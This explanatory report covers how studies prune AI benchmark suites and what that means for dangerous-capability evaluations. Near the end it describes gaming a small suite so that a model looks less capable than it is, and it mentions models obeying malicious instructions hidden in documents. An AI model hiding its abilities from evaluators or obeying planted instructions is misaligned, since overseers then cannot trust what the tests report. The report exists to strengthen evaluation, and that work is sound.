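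A few known dangerous models could still help with the choice between B and C. Evaluators could run A on them, then run C on the ones A misses to see what share C also misses. Suppose they think this share is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If they rely on the average of 60%, C is worth only 0.03 at the 2.5% threshold. If they could learn the true rate first, C would be worth 0.31 at a rate of 40% and 0 at 80%, or 0.16 on average. Learning the rate would therefore be worth up to 0.12, four times as much as running C without knowing it. A handful of models would give only a rough estimate of the rate, so the real figure would be lower.

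## Three 2026 audits of how far AI benchmarks overlap

An ordinary table of test scores can't show whether two tests share errors, but such tables are easy to get. In 2026, three research teams used them to measure the overlap among AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and each team shortened a long list of benchmarks. Almost all of these benchmarks measure general skills, but evaluators could easily use the same methods to prune a suite of danger evaluations.

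All three teams used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

### Twelve benchmarks of spatial skill

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, studied benchmarks for models that control robots or reason about physical space. They gathered scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks, taking 405 from published reports and producing another 159 themselves.

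The correlations between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.487, but two pairs were nearly interchangeable. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which use questions about the objects in a single image, had a correlation of 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which require the model to point to a place in an image, had a correlation of 0.860. An average over all 12 benchmarks therefore counts each pair's shared skill twice. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking.

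To build a smaller suite, they repeatedly added the benchmark b with the highest score, given the set S they had already chosen:

U(b | S) = g(b) × (1 − R²)

Here g(b) measures how widely benchmark b separates the models, using the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two models' scores divided by twice the mean score. R² is the share of the variance in b's scores that a linear regression on the chosen benchmarks can explain, so 1 − R² is the share that is new. The formula multiplies g(b) by 1 − R², so a benchmark gets a score near zero if either factor is near zero.

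| Step | Benchmark | Separation | New share of variance | Score | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 100% | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 91% | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 75% | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 91% | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 22% | 0.058 | 85.0% |

Navasardyan and Davtyan stopped at four benchmarks, a minimal suite with 78.5% of the total score of all 12. Where2Place separates models better than any benchmark except RefSpatial-Bench, but it comes fifth because the first four already reproduce 78% of its variance. The suite was fairly stable. Whichever benchmark they forced into first place, RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube and VSI-Bench ended up in the first four.

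### Fifty-four agent benchmarks

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, including coding, research and web-search tasks. They ran each model with two sets of supporting software, making 16 configurations, and used more than $300,000 of computing in total.

Shi and colleagues select benchmarks using only correlation. They start with the benchmark that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, ignoring the sign. At each later step, they add the benchmark whose highest correlation with any already chosen is smallest. For the first twelve benchmarks, that highest correlation was below 0.7. It was 0.70 for the thirteenth, a coding benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, and at least 0.70 for every benchmark after it. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent signal in the 54.

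Eight models are very few for this purpose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the scores, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A different set of eight models might therefore have produced a different set of twelve benchmarks.

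### Forty-four candidates cut to twenty-three

In *InfiX-V1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose a suite of benchmarks to compare a language model they had built with its rivals. They started with 44 candidate benchmarks and favoured those that appeared most often in 24 published reports on similar models. They kept only one from each group of near-duplicates, meaning benchmarks in the same subject area with correlations above 0.6. They also dropped benchmarks that were both rarely reported and of low measured quality, which left 23.

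| How the suite was chosen | Mean redundancy | Reliability | Average number of reports using each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.349 | 0.883 | 11.0 |
| At random (average of 5,000 draws) | 0.376 | 0.866 | 9.1 |
| By popularity alone | 0.409 | 0.867 | 12.7 |

Redundancy here is a benchmark's average correlation with other benchmarks in the same subject area. The chosen suite is only slightly less redundant than a typical random one. The middle 90% of random suites had a redundancy between 0.337 and 0.417. If those values follow a bell curve, about one random suite in eight would overlap as little as the chosen one.

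The most popular benchmarks overlapped more than a typical random selection. Developers tend to report both a well-known benchmark and its improved successor, such as the general knowledge exam MMLU and its cleaned-up version. A developer who copies a rival's list of danger evaluations could end up with near-duplicates in the same way.

### A noisy benchmark can look independent

The selection rule that Shi and colleagues used would tend to choose a benchmark early if its scores were random, because random scores correlate with nothing. Some of its actual choices look suspicious. The first was CodePDE, which has only five tasks. The twelve also include SLDBench, with eight tasks, and CyberGym, with ten. On SLDBench, even the average of five runs by one model had a standard error of about 10 percentage points. On CodePDE, with the same supporting software, GPT-5 mini passed 8 of 15 attempts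 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model overall, passed 4. That could be a real difference in skill or just luck.

Suppose half the variation in a test's scores is noise. If evaluators ran an exact copy of the test, with fresh noise, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only 0.5. A rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would count the two copies as independent.

A technical problem can also make a benchmark seem to measure a distinct skill. On ResearchCodeBench, another of the twelve, GPT-5.4 scored 0.6% with one set of supporting software and 86.6% with the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% and 83.3%. This benchmark's unusual ranking probably reflects the software more than the models' abilities.

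Navasardyan and Davtyan include separation in their formula partly to handle noise. If every model gets nearly the same score, chance decides their order, and a low g(b) rules the benchmark out. But this works only when the noise is small in absolute terms. A test that scored each of ten questions by coin toss would have an expected separation of 0.18, higher than that of any benchmark in their audit except the two pointing benchmarks. RefSpatial-Bench would predict almost none of the test's variance, so the test would score about 0.17 and rank second, ahead of MindCube. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a benchmark may be hard to predict because it is noisy, and that checking this requires repeated runs.

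Their measure of separation also depends on whether evaluators count successes or failures. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests when users try jailbreaks, is also among the twelve in the agent audit. All but one of the 16 configurations scored between 0.87 and 0.97, which gives a separation of 0.03, lower than that of any of the spatial benchmarks. If evaluators reported the share of successful jailbreaks instead of refusals, the gaps between models would be the same but the mean would be much lower, so the separation would be 0.33. The standard deviation avoids this problem because it is the same either way.

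Evaluators can best protect against noise by measuring it. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model's answers flipped between versions saved near the end of training. They also split each benchmark's questions in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike, which is the reliability in the table above. Evaluators can then compare a correlation with the highest value the tests' reliability allows. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.45 between them would be 0.9 without the noise, so they may be near-copies.

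### Correlation across models is not shared error

Correlation can be a misleading guide to which tests to drop, even when the tests are perfectly reliable. Tests A and C from the release decision err for unrelated reasons, but their results still correlate across a mixed group of models because both tend to clear safe models and flag dangerous ones.

Suppose half the models in the group are dangerous. A clears 60% of the group and C clears 70%, so if their results were unrelated, 42% of the models would be cleared by both. The actual share is 48% (15% of the dangerous models and 81% of the safe ones), which gives a correlation of 0.27. The correlation is 0 within both the dangerous group and the safe group.

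| Pair of tests | Dangerous models only | Safe models only | All models, 10% dangerous | All models, 50% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| A and its near-copy B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Two very accurate tests with unrelated errors | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The tests in the last row each clear 5% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. When half the models are dangerous, the tests' correlation is 0.81, so a rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would discard one of them. That would be a serious mistake, because a clear result on one test lowers the chance of danger from 50% to 5%, and a clear result on the other lowers it further, to 0.3%. The tests agree so often because both are accurate, so greater accuracy makes the rule more likely to discard one.

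A low correlation with test A doesn't guarantee that another test will catch what A missed. Suppose only one model in a hundred is dangerous, and tests B and C are each as accurate as A. B makes its errors independently of A. C does too on safe models, but it misses 90% of the dangerous models that A misses. The correlation with A is 0.04 for B and 0.06 for C. Both would pass any plausible cut-off, and sampling error would hide the difference, because nearly all the data come from safe models.

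In their audit of spatial benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general capability from nine benchmarks that don't test spatial skill, then removed from the spatial scores whatever this capability could predict. The mean correlation between spatial benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of reasoning and planning for robots, fell from 0.729 to 0.197. Dropping one benchmark from every pair whose raw scores correlated above 0.7 would have removed one of these two, although they have little in common beyond general capability. The two near-substitute pairs still had correlations of about 0.8, so the benchmarks in each pair do seem to measure the same narrow skills.

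Danger evaluators can't simply make the same adjustment. If the hypothesis is that a model could help someone build a weapon, general capability is part of what makes the model dangerous, so removing it would also remove some of the corroboration. Evaluators need to compare models that are alike in whether they are dangerous, and models of equal capability may differ in that respect.

### What this means for danger evaluations

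The three audits are good evidence that a few benchmarks can rank models almost as well as many benchmarks can, and that averaging benchmark scores can count one skill several times. But ranking models is a different task from judging whether one model is dangerous. Two tests that rank 50 models almost identically may still disagree about the one model a developer wants to release, and that disagreement could stop the release.

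Studies of safety benchmarks find less agreement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues warn that this does not prove the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

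They also compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they sorted scoring formats only by whether an AI judge did the grading, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. In the terms of the variety-of-evidence models, the grader is part of the source and the concept is closer to the aspect. This gives evaluators a reason to vary the grader as well as the topic, although these results are also correlations across models and can't prove that the benchmarks share errors.

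After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. This correlation is not enough to determine whether they correctly identify the same unsafe models, in which case a developer should want both, or are wrong about the same models.

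### The data a danger audit would need

To tell these explanations apart, auditors need a way to know which models are dangerous that doesn't rely on the tests they are studying. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use several tests for one disease. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the accuracy of a sequence of tests depends on how the results are related among patients with the same true condition. Studies of each test in isolation can't measure that relationship.

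*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* takes the share of healthy animals that both tests correctly clear and subtracts the share expected if the tests were independent. On safe models, the difference is 0.873 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.063 for A and B, and zero for A and C. Auditors would have to repeat the calculation for dangerous models.

If auditors don't know which models are actually dangerous, running the same tests on more models doesn't solve the problem. Two yes-or-no tests sort models into four categories, and the shares in three of them determine the fourth. Auditors would have to estimate seven unknowns from those three figures: the share of dangerous models, two error rates for each test, and the overlap between the tests among dangerous models and among safe ones. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* concludes that researchers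 in this position need outside information about at least four of the seven. Auditors could assume that the tests are conditionally independent, but *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers this tenable only if the tests rest on different biology, such as an examination for visible tissue damage and a genetic test.

Auditors of danger evaluations could get the ground truth from models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous or, for some hypotheses, from a more expensive test. For example, a large uplift trial might establish whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and auditors could then compare the results of cheaper tests with the trial's results. The trial would have to avoid the cheaper tests' weaknesses, or both could give the same wrong answer.

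Auditors would also need every test's results on the same models, including models an earlier test had flagged. Developers often skip later tests once they have an answer, and Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from such sequences are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the missing results. Repeated runs would show how much of each score is noise. Records of the model version, tools and grader would help explain why two tests failed to flag the same model.

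The number of known dangerous models is likely to be the tightest limit. If auditors had 100, A would miss about 30 of them. If C then missed half of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate among models A misses would be about 32% to 68%. In the release decision with a 2.5% threshold, C is worth running only if that rate is below 62%, so even 100 known dangerous models might not be enough to decide whether to run it.

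## Choosing a few benchmarks to stand for many

Auditors who lack known dangerous models can still answer the easier question of which few benchmarks would let them predict the scores on all the rest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares several ways to choose them. The first version, from May, recommended a method that the November version drops. The November version's advice is sound for saving money on general benchmarks, but pruning a danger suite the same way could remove its only test of a serious threat.

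### Predicting scores nobody measured

Smola arranges published scores in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. One matrix covers 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. Another, called MERGED, pools nine collections of results for 118 models, but only 31% of its cells contain a score.

The columns tend to rise and fall together, so a matrix contains less information than its size suggests. Principal component analysis measures this by combining the columns into new, uncorrelated scores called components. The first component captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In three of the matrices, the first 2, 6 and 8 components, respectively, explain 90% of the variance.

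To predict a missing score, Smola first puts every benchmark on a common scale, where 0 is the average model's score and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With one measured score, the predicted score on another benchmark is the measured score times the correlation between the two benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.8, a model that scores 2 on the first should score about 1.6 on the second. The prediction explains 0.64 of the variance in the second benchmark's scores, which is the correlation squared.

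With several measured benchmarks, linear regression weights them so that it doesn't count their shared information twice. If A is the set of chosen benchmarks, the share of benchmark j's variance that they explain together is

R²(j, A) = R_jA × R_AA⁻¹ × R_Aj

where R_AA contains the correlations among the chosen benchmarks, and R_jA and R_Aj contain their correlations with j.

### Four objectives

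Choosing a few benchmarks resembles sensor placement, in which engineers decide where in a building to put a few thermometers. Two of the objectives come from that field and measure information. The other two measure coverage, meaning how well the chosen benchmarks represent all of them. In the formulas, U is the set of unchosen benchmarks and det is the determinant. The determinant of a table of correlations is 1 if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they get closer to duplicating one another.

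| Objective | Formula | What scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | log det R_AA | Chosen benchmarks that differ from one another |
| Mutual information | ½ log (det R_AA × det R_UU / det R) | Chosen and unchosen scores that share a lot of information |
| Explained variance | sum over all j of R²(j, A) | Chosen benchmarks that together predict every benchmark well |
| Facility location | sum over all j of the largest correlation between j and any chosen benchmark | A close stand-in for every benchmark |

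Facility location is named after problems such as choosing sites for warehouses, where each customer uses the nearest warehouse. The method counts negative correlations as zero. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) had used it to choose individual prompts, and Smola adopted it from that paper.

Smola illustrates the differences with a toy suite of three near-identical chemistry tests, two other tests, an average and an outlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.95 with one another. The other two tests cover law and coding, and have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and with each chemistry test. The average combines the law and coding scores, plus noise that makes up 2% of its variance. The outlier is unrelated to everything else.

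| Candidate for the first pick | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry test | 3.56 | 2.95 | 1.88 |
| Law or coding | 2.57 | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| The average | 3.30 | 2.37 | 2.82 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both coverage objectives favour a chemistry test, which stands in for the other two chemistry tests. Mutual information favours the average because the law and coding scores together predict it almost perfectly. But the average alone predicts each of those scores only moderately well, and chemistry scores poorly.

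Every benchmark has the same entropy on this scale, so entropy alone can't determine the first pick. If explained variance breaks the tie, as in Smola's final version, the first pick is a chemistry test. The second is the outlier, because maximizing entropy means adding the benchmark that the current selection predicts worst. Under the coverage objectives, the second pick is the average. A chemistry test and the average explain 60% of the variance in the remaining five benchmarks, compared with 39% for a chemistry test and the outlier.

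### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Checking every possible selection soon becomes impractical, so Smola uses greedy selection, adding one benchmark at a time. How close this comes to the best selection depends on whether the objective has diminishing returns. Mathematicians call such an objective submodular: a benchmark never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. If every benchmark in A is also in B, and benchmark i is in neither, then

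F(A with i) − F(A) ≥ F(B with i) − F(B)

Facility location meets this condition. As a selection grows, each benchmark's best stand-in stays the same or improves, so a new benchmark adds no more than it would have added to the smaller selection. The facility location value also never falls as benchmarks are added.

Together, these two properties guarantee that k benchmarks chosen greedily have at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of k. Suppose the best set beats the current selection by some gap. Adding all k of its benchmarks would close the gap, and because returns diminish, their separate gains must add up to at least that much. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

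The guarantee for greedy selection is weaker than it sounds, because each chosen benchmark counts as perfectly covered by itself. Suppose the best five of ten benchmarks have a facility location value of 7.5. Greedy selection is then guaranteed a value of only about 4.7, but any five benchmarks would score at least 5. Greedy selection does much better in practice. On each of four main matrices, greedy sets of three averaged at least 98.8% of the best possible value.

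Explained variance doesn't have diminishing returns, because two benchmarks can explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. Suppose one benchmark measures mathematics, a second measures mathematics and reading equally, and three more measure mostly reading. The mathematics benchmark alone predicts only part of the second. Once the second is in the selection, adding mathematics lets the regression subtract the mathematical part and isolate reading, which predicts the other three. If reading accounts for 90% of the variance in those three, Smola's formula gives the mathematics benchmark a gain of 1.50 when it is chosen first and 1.85 when it is added after the second. Explained variance has only a guarantee that depends on the data. For sets of two, that guarantee averaged 51% to 60% of the best value on the main matrices.

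Mutual information between the chosen and unchosen benchmarks has diminishing returns, but it can fall as more are chosen. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95, choosing one gives 1.68 bits, while choosing both gives 0 because none remain unchosen. Ordinary greedy selection therefore has no known fixed guarantee for mutual information. A randomised version guarantees 1/e of the best value on average, but its selections predicted scores no better. Entropy also has diminishing returns, but adding a benchmark never raises it on this scale, so the 63% guarantee applies only to an adjusted formula.

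These guarantees apply to the objective, which is calculated from estimated correlations. If the estimates are wrong, a selection can come close to the best possible value and still predict badly.

### Which objective predicted best

Smola compared the methods on eleven matrices, some of which share data. For each matrix, Smola randomly divided the models into ten groups five times and held out each group in turn, making 50 splits. In each split, Smola used the other nine groups to calculate the correlations and choose the benchmarks, then tested the predictions on the held-out group.

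The measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score of the earlier models, and negative for worse predictions. The table gives the average results for five chosen benchmarks on the main matrices. MTEB contains tasks for models that represent text as lists of numbers, and BenchPress contains scores from company reports, papers and leaderboards.

| Matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
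|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MERGED | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Facility location did significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 combinations of matrix and selection size, and was never significantly worse. The result against entropy was the same. Explained variance beat facility location in six combinations, but by at most 0.005. Smola recommends facility location because it has a guarantee and its selections are easy to interpret.

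On MMLU, for example, it chose the same five subjects in every split. Professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 other subjects, a subject called "miscellaneous" for 21, and elementary mathematics for four. It chose college mathematics and abstract algebra because earlier picks had covered them worst, though neither was the best stand-in for any other subject.

Random choice did almost as well as careful choice on MMLU, where nearly any five subjects capture the few dominant components. Careful choice matters more when the selection is very small. On MTEB, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark, but by only 0.023 with five, which was not significant.

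On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than random choice for any selection size, because the correlations were too poorly estimated to identify good stand-ins. Based on those estimates, explained variance should have reached an R² of 0.756 with five benchmarks, but it reached −0.085. MERGED had the same problem when Smola estimated its correlations from only a tenth of the models. Facility location then scored 0.137 and random choice 0.142.

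Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, seem to contradict this. They used a later and larger version of BenchPress, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and a different prediction method. Five chosen benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points, and the chosen sets clearly beat random ones. But they chose the five using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they counted the five themselves as predictions with no error. They warn against expecting the same accuracy elsewhere.

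Their stricter test used 27 models released after the data behind the predictions. With five randomly chosen scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. The two figures cover different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a few scores can predict many others even without careful selection. Smola's result is better evidence on whether choosing carefully helps when data are sparse.

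### The withdrawn recommendation

Smola's first version recommended mutual information, partly because it beat entropy for small selections. It did so because rounding errors had arbitrarily broken the tie at entropy's first step. With a sensible tie-breaking rule, entropy's first pick on MMLU had an R² of 0.860, against 0.832 for mutual information, and mutual information was not ahead in any of the 50 splits.

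The first version also didn't test facility location. Yao and colleagues then found that it matched or beat entropy and mutual information for most selection sizes on MMLU and MTEB. The new version withdraws the recommendation and explains why mutual information falls behind. On MERGED, as in the toy suite, mutual information selected a benchmark that was easy to predict from the others but less useful for predicting them. The benchmark it usually selected first was the overall score on a chat benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto. By the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explained 95% of the variance in that score, but using it to predict them gave an R² of only 0.170, compared with 0.533 for MMLU's astronomy subject.

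### Costs and newer models

Some benchmarks cost far more to run than others, so Smola also limited how many questions each method could use. The 57 MMLU subjects have 14,042 questions, and the shortest has 100, so a limit of 1% leaves room for only one short subject. When facility location chose by gain per question, it picked a subject with an R² of 0.836. Following the original order and skipping subjects that didn't fit gave 0.373, worse than random choice at 0.707.

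Choosing the cheapest subjects first did slightly better than facility location at three of the seven budgets. It lost this advantage at almost every budget when Smola added a fixed setup cost for each benchmark. Evaluators of AI danger should include setup costs, because an agent task or a human study can take weeks to prepare even if it contains few questions.

A selection also has to work for models that don't exist yet. With five benchmarks, facility location predicted newer models' scores best on two of three matrices and came close to the best on the third. Part of that success came from detecting that newer models were better in general. On a matrix from the research group Epoch AI, models released after the start of 2025 scored far above earlier ones. When Smola measured the predictions against the newer models' own average, no method did better than guessing that average. This matters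 for danger evaluations because evaluators often need to judge a model stronger than any they have tested.

### The outlier may be the test that matters

Suppose the outlier in the toy suite is the only test of whether a model can break into power stations. If only two tests could be kept, facility location would choose a chemistry test and the average. The outlier has zero correlation with both, so every model would be predicted to get the mean score on it, including a model that could shut down a power grid.

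Facility location does choose the outlier third, after the other tests have reasonable stand-ins. An unrelated test always adds exactly 1 to the score, so facility location picks it only when no other candidate adds more. In a large suite, this could take many picks. Suppose a suite has one outlier and 20 unrelated groups of three tests, each like the chemistry group. The first test from each group adds 2.9, so the outlier comes 21st. The first 20 picks reach 95% of the highest possible score, but none of them covers the outlier's threat.

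Some benchmarks in real suites are hard to predict from the others. Shi and colleagues audited agent benchmarks and found that their predictions of scores on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, were typically off by about 17 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the other benchmarks cover those skills poorly, although a noisy benchmark would also be hard to predict.

These methods also can't judge what a test would add if it has found no dangerous model so far, because its scores don't vary and so have no correlation with anything. But a test of an extreme ability should give the same result for every model until one is dangerous.

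Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) pruned six safety benchmarks, including one on weapons-related biology knowledge, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They chose each prompt based on how the model had answered earlier ones. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts were enough to rank models almost as the full benchmark does, with a correlation of 0.91.

Using so few prompts makes ranking models much less work, but AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six prompts can test only a few of them. A model could receive the right rank even if the prompts missed a category in which it gives dangerous help. When Spagliardi and colleagues choose fixed sets of prompts, they also discard those on which models hardly differ, which would include any that every current model handles safely. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can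 refuse direct requests for harm and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.

Yao and colleagues point out that if a pruned suite overestimates one ability and underestimates another, the errors can cancel and leave the overall score almost exactly right. They therefore also measure the error for each type of ability. Danger evaluators could do the same for each threat, because overestimating a model's chemistry skills doesn't make up for underestimating its hacking skills.

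### Predicting scores and learning about danger

Smola's case against mutual information doesn't apply to the mutual information used in the release decision. Smola's version measures how much the chosen scores reduce uncertainty about the other scores, while the version in the release decision measures how much a result reduces uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous. One can be at its maximum when the other is zero. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous because they can attack power stations, and the outlier identifies them without error. It would remove all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about danger, but its mutual information with the other scores would still be zero.

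If tests are conditionally independent given the model's level of danger, greedy selection is guaranteed to capture at least 63% as much information about danger as the best set of the same size. Tests that share causes of error break that condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply when evaluators most need help avoiding redundant tests.

To test what happens when a new kind of benchmark appears, Smola also hid one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five from the rest, and used those five to predict the hidden group.

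| Matrix | Chosen without the hidden group | Random choice | Chosen from outside the group, but to predict it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| MTEB | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.707 |
| MERGED | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.367 |

On MTEB and MERGED, facility location predicted the hidden group no better than random choice. It did slightly better on MMLU, where a single general ability links all the subjects. So if a developer chose a small suite before it had any tests for manipulation, for example, it has little reason to think the suite would represent those tests well.

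The last column suggests a partial remedy. When the objective included the hidden group among the benchmarks to predict, results improved significantly on both MTEB and MMLU, though the improvement on MMLU was small. Once a few models have results on a new kind of danger test, evaluators should add it to the tests that the small suite must represent.

That alone may not be enough, since one new test would still count no more than any other. Evaluators could multiply its coverage by a weight that reflects how much harm the threat could do. Facility location keeps its guarantee as long as no weight is negative. In the toy suite, a weight of 4 would make the outlier the first pick. Evaluators have to choose the weight by judging the threat, because correlations contain no information about harm.

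When few models have taken the danger tests, the correlations may be as unreliable as those in BenchPress. Yao and colleagues' method needs no earlier scores because it chooses prompts by the similarity of their text. They used 70 to 200 prompts to represent 35 benchmarks containing more than 61,000. The method could remove repeated questions from a new danger evaluation. But similar text mostly indicates a similar topic, and two differently worded tests could still share a broken tool or a poor grader.

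Dropping a test seems safest when others cover the same threat and evaluators have checked whether the tests could fail for different reasons. If two virology question sets use the same format and grader and rank models alike, dropping one could free money for a laboratory study. If a test's results are reliable, a low correlation with tests of other threats is a reason to keep it.

### Gaming a small suite

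A small fixed suite gives developers a clear target. Smola warns that they might improve their results on the chosen benchmarks without improving their systems in general. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve. They still see value in running a predictable benchmark, because it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the test data before.

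Gaming a danger evaluation would usually mean making a model look less capable or better behaved. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the questions on one chemistry test, which lowers its score by 2 standard deviations but leaves its knowledge intact. If the pruned suite contains only that test, the predicted scores on the other two chemistry tests fall by 1.9 standard deviations. Running the full suite would reveal the mismatch, because the model would still do well on those two tests.

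This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers tend to fix the failures they see, and they see fewer with a small suite. The correlations that justified dropping the other benchmarks came from models whose developers were not specifically trying to do well on the ones that were kept, so those correlations may not hold once the small suite is in use.

Smola ran a related test by raising some models' scores on one benchmark, as if its questions had leaked into their training data. Even when 30% of the models had raised scores, the strongest version of the test, neither coverage objective put that benchmark among its first five picks. Entropy put it there in 90% of the trials on MTEB, because the inflated scores were harder to predict. The coverage results are mildly reassuring about choosing a suite from contaminated data, but they don't show what happens when a developer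 knows which benchmarks were selected and then games them.

The study suggests two remedies: making some benchmarks mandatory and running the full suite periodically. Evaluators can select the mandatory tests first and let facility location choose the rest, and the gain from adding a test still shrinks as the selection grows. In the toy suite, making the outlier mandatory would leave room for one other test, and the selection would explain 39% of the remaining variance instead of 60%. That loss seems acceptable if the outlier is the only test of a severe threat.

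But developers can game mandatory tests too, so evaluators also need the full runs to check whether the chosen tests still predict the others. Without those runs, nobody would have new scores on the dropped tests to use in a new selection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their selection as specific to one snapshot of the data and advise repeating the process when the data change.

Running the full suite on a fixed schedule, such as on every fourth model, could be dangerous because three models could come out between full runs. It would be safer to require a full run whenever a model clearly surpasses its predecessors, because predictions from older models are least reliable then.

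Evaluators could also run a few dropped tests on each new model, choosing them at random and not telling the developer which. If they ran four out of 20 each time, any particular test would have a 20% chance of being run on a given model and a 67% chance of being run at least once in five releases. That might discourage gaming, but if only one dropped test could detect a danger, evaluators would have an 80% chance of missing that danger in a given model, so that test should be mandatory.
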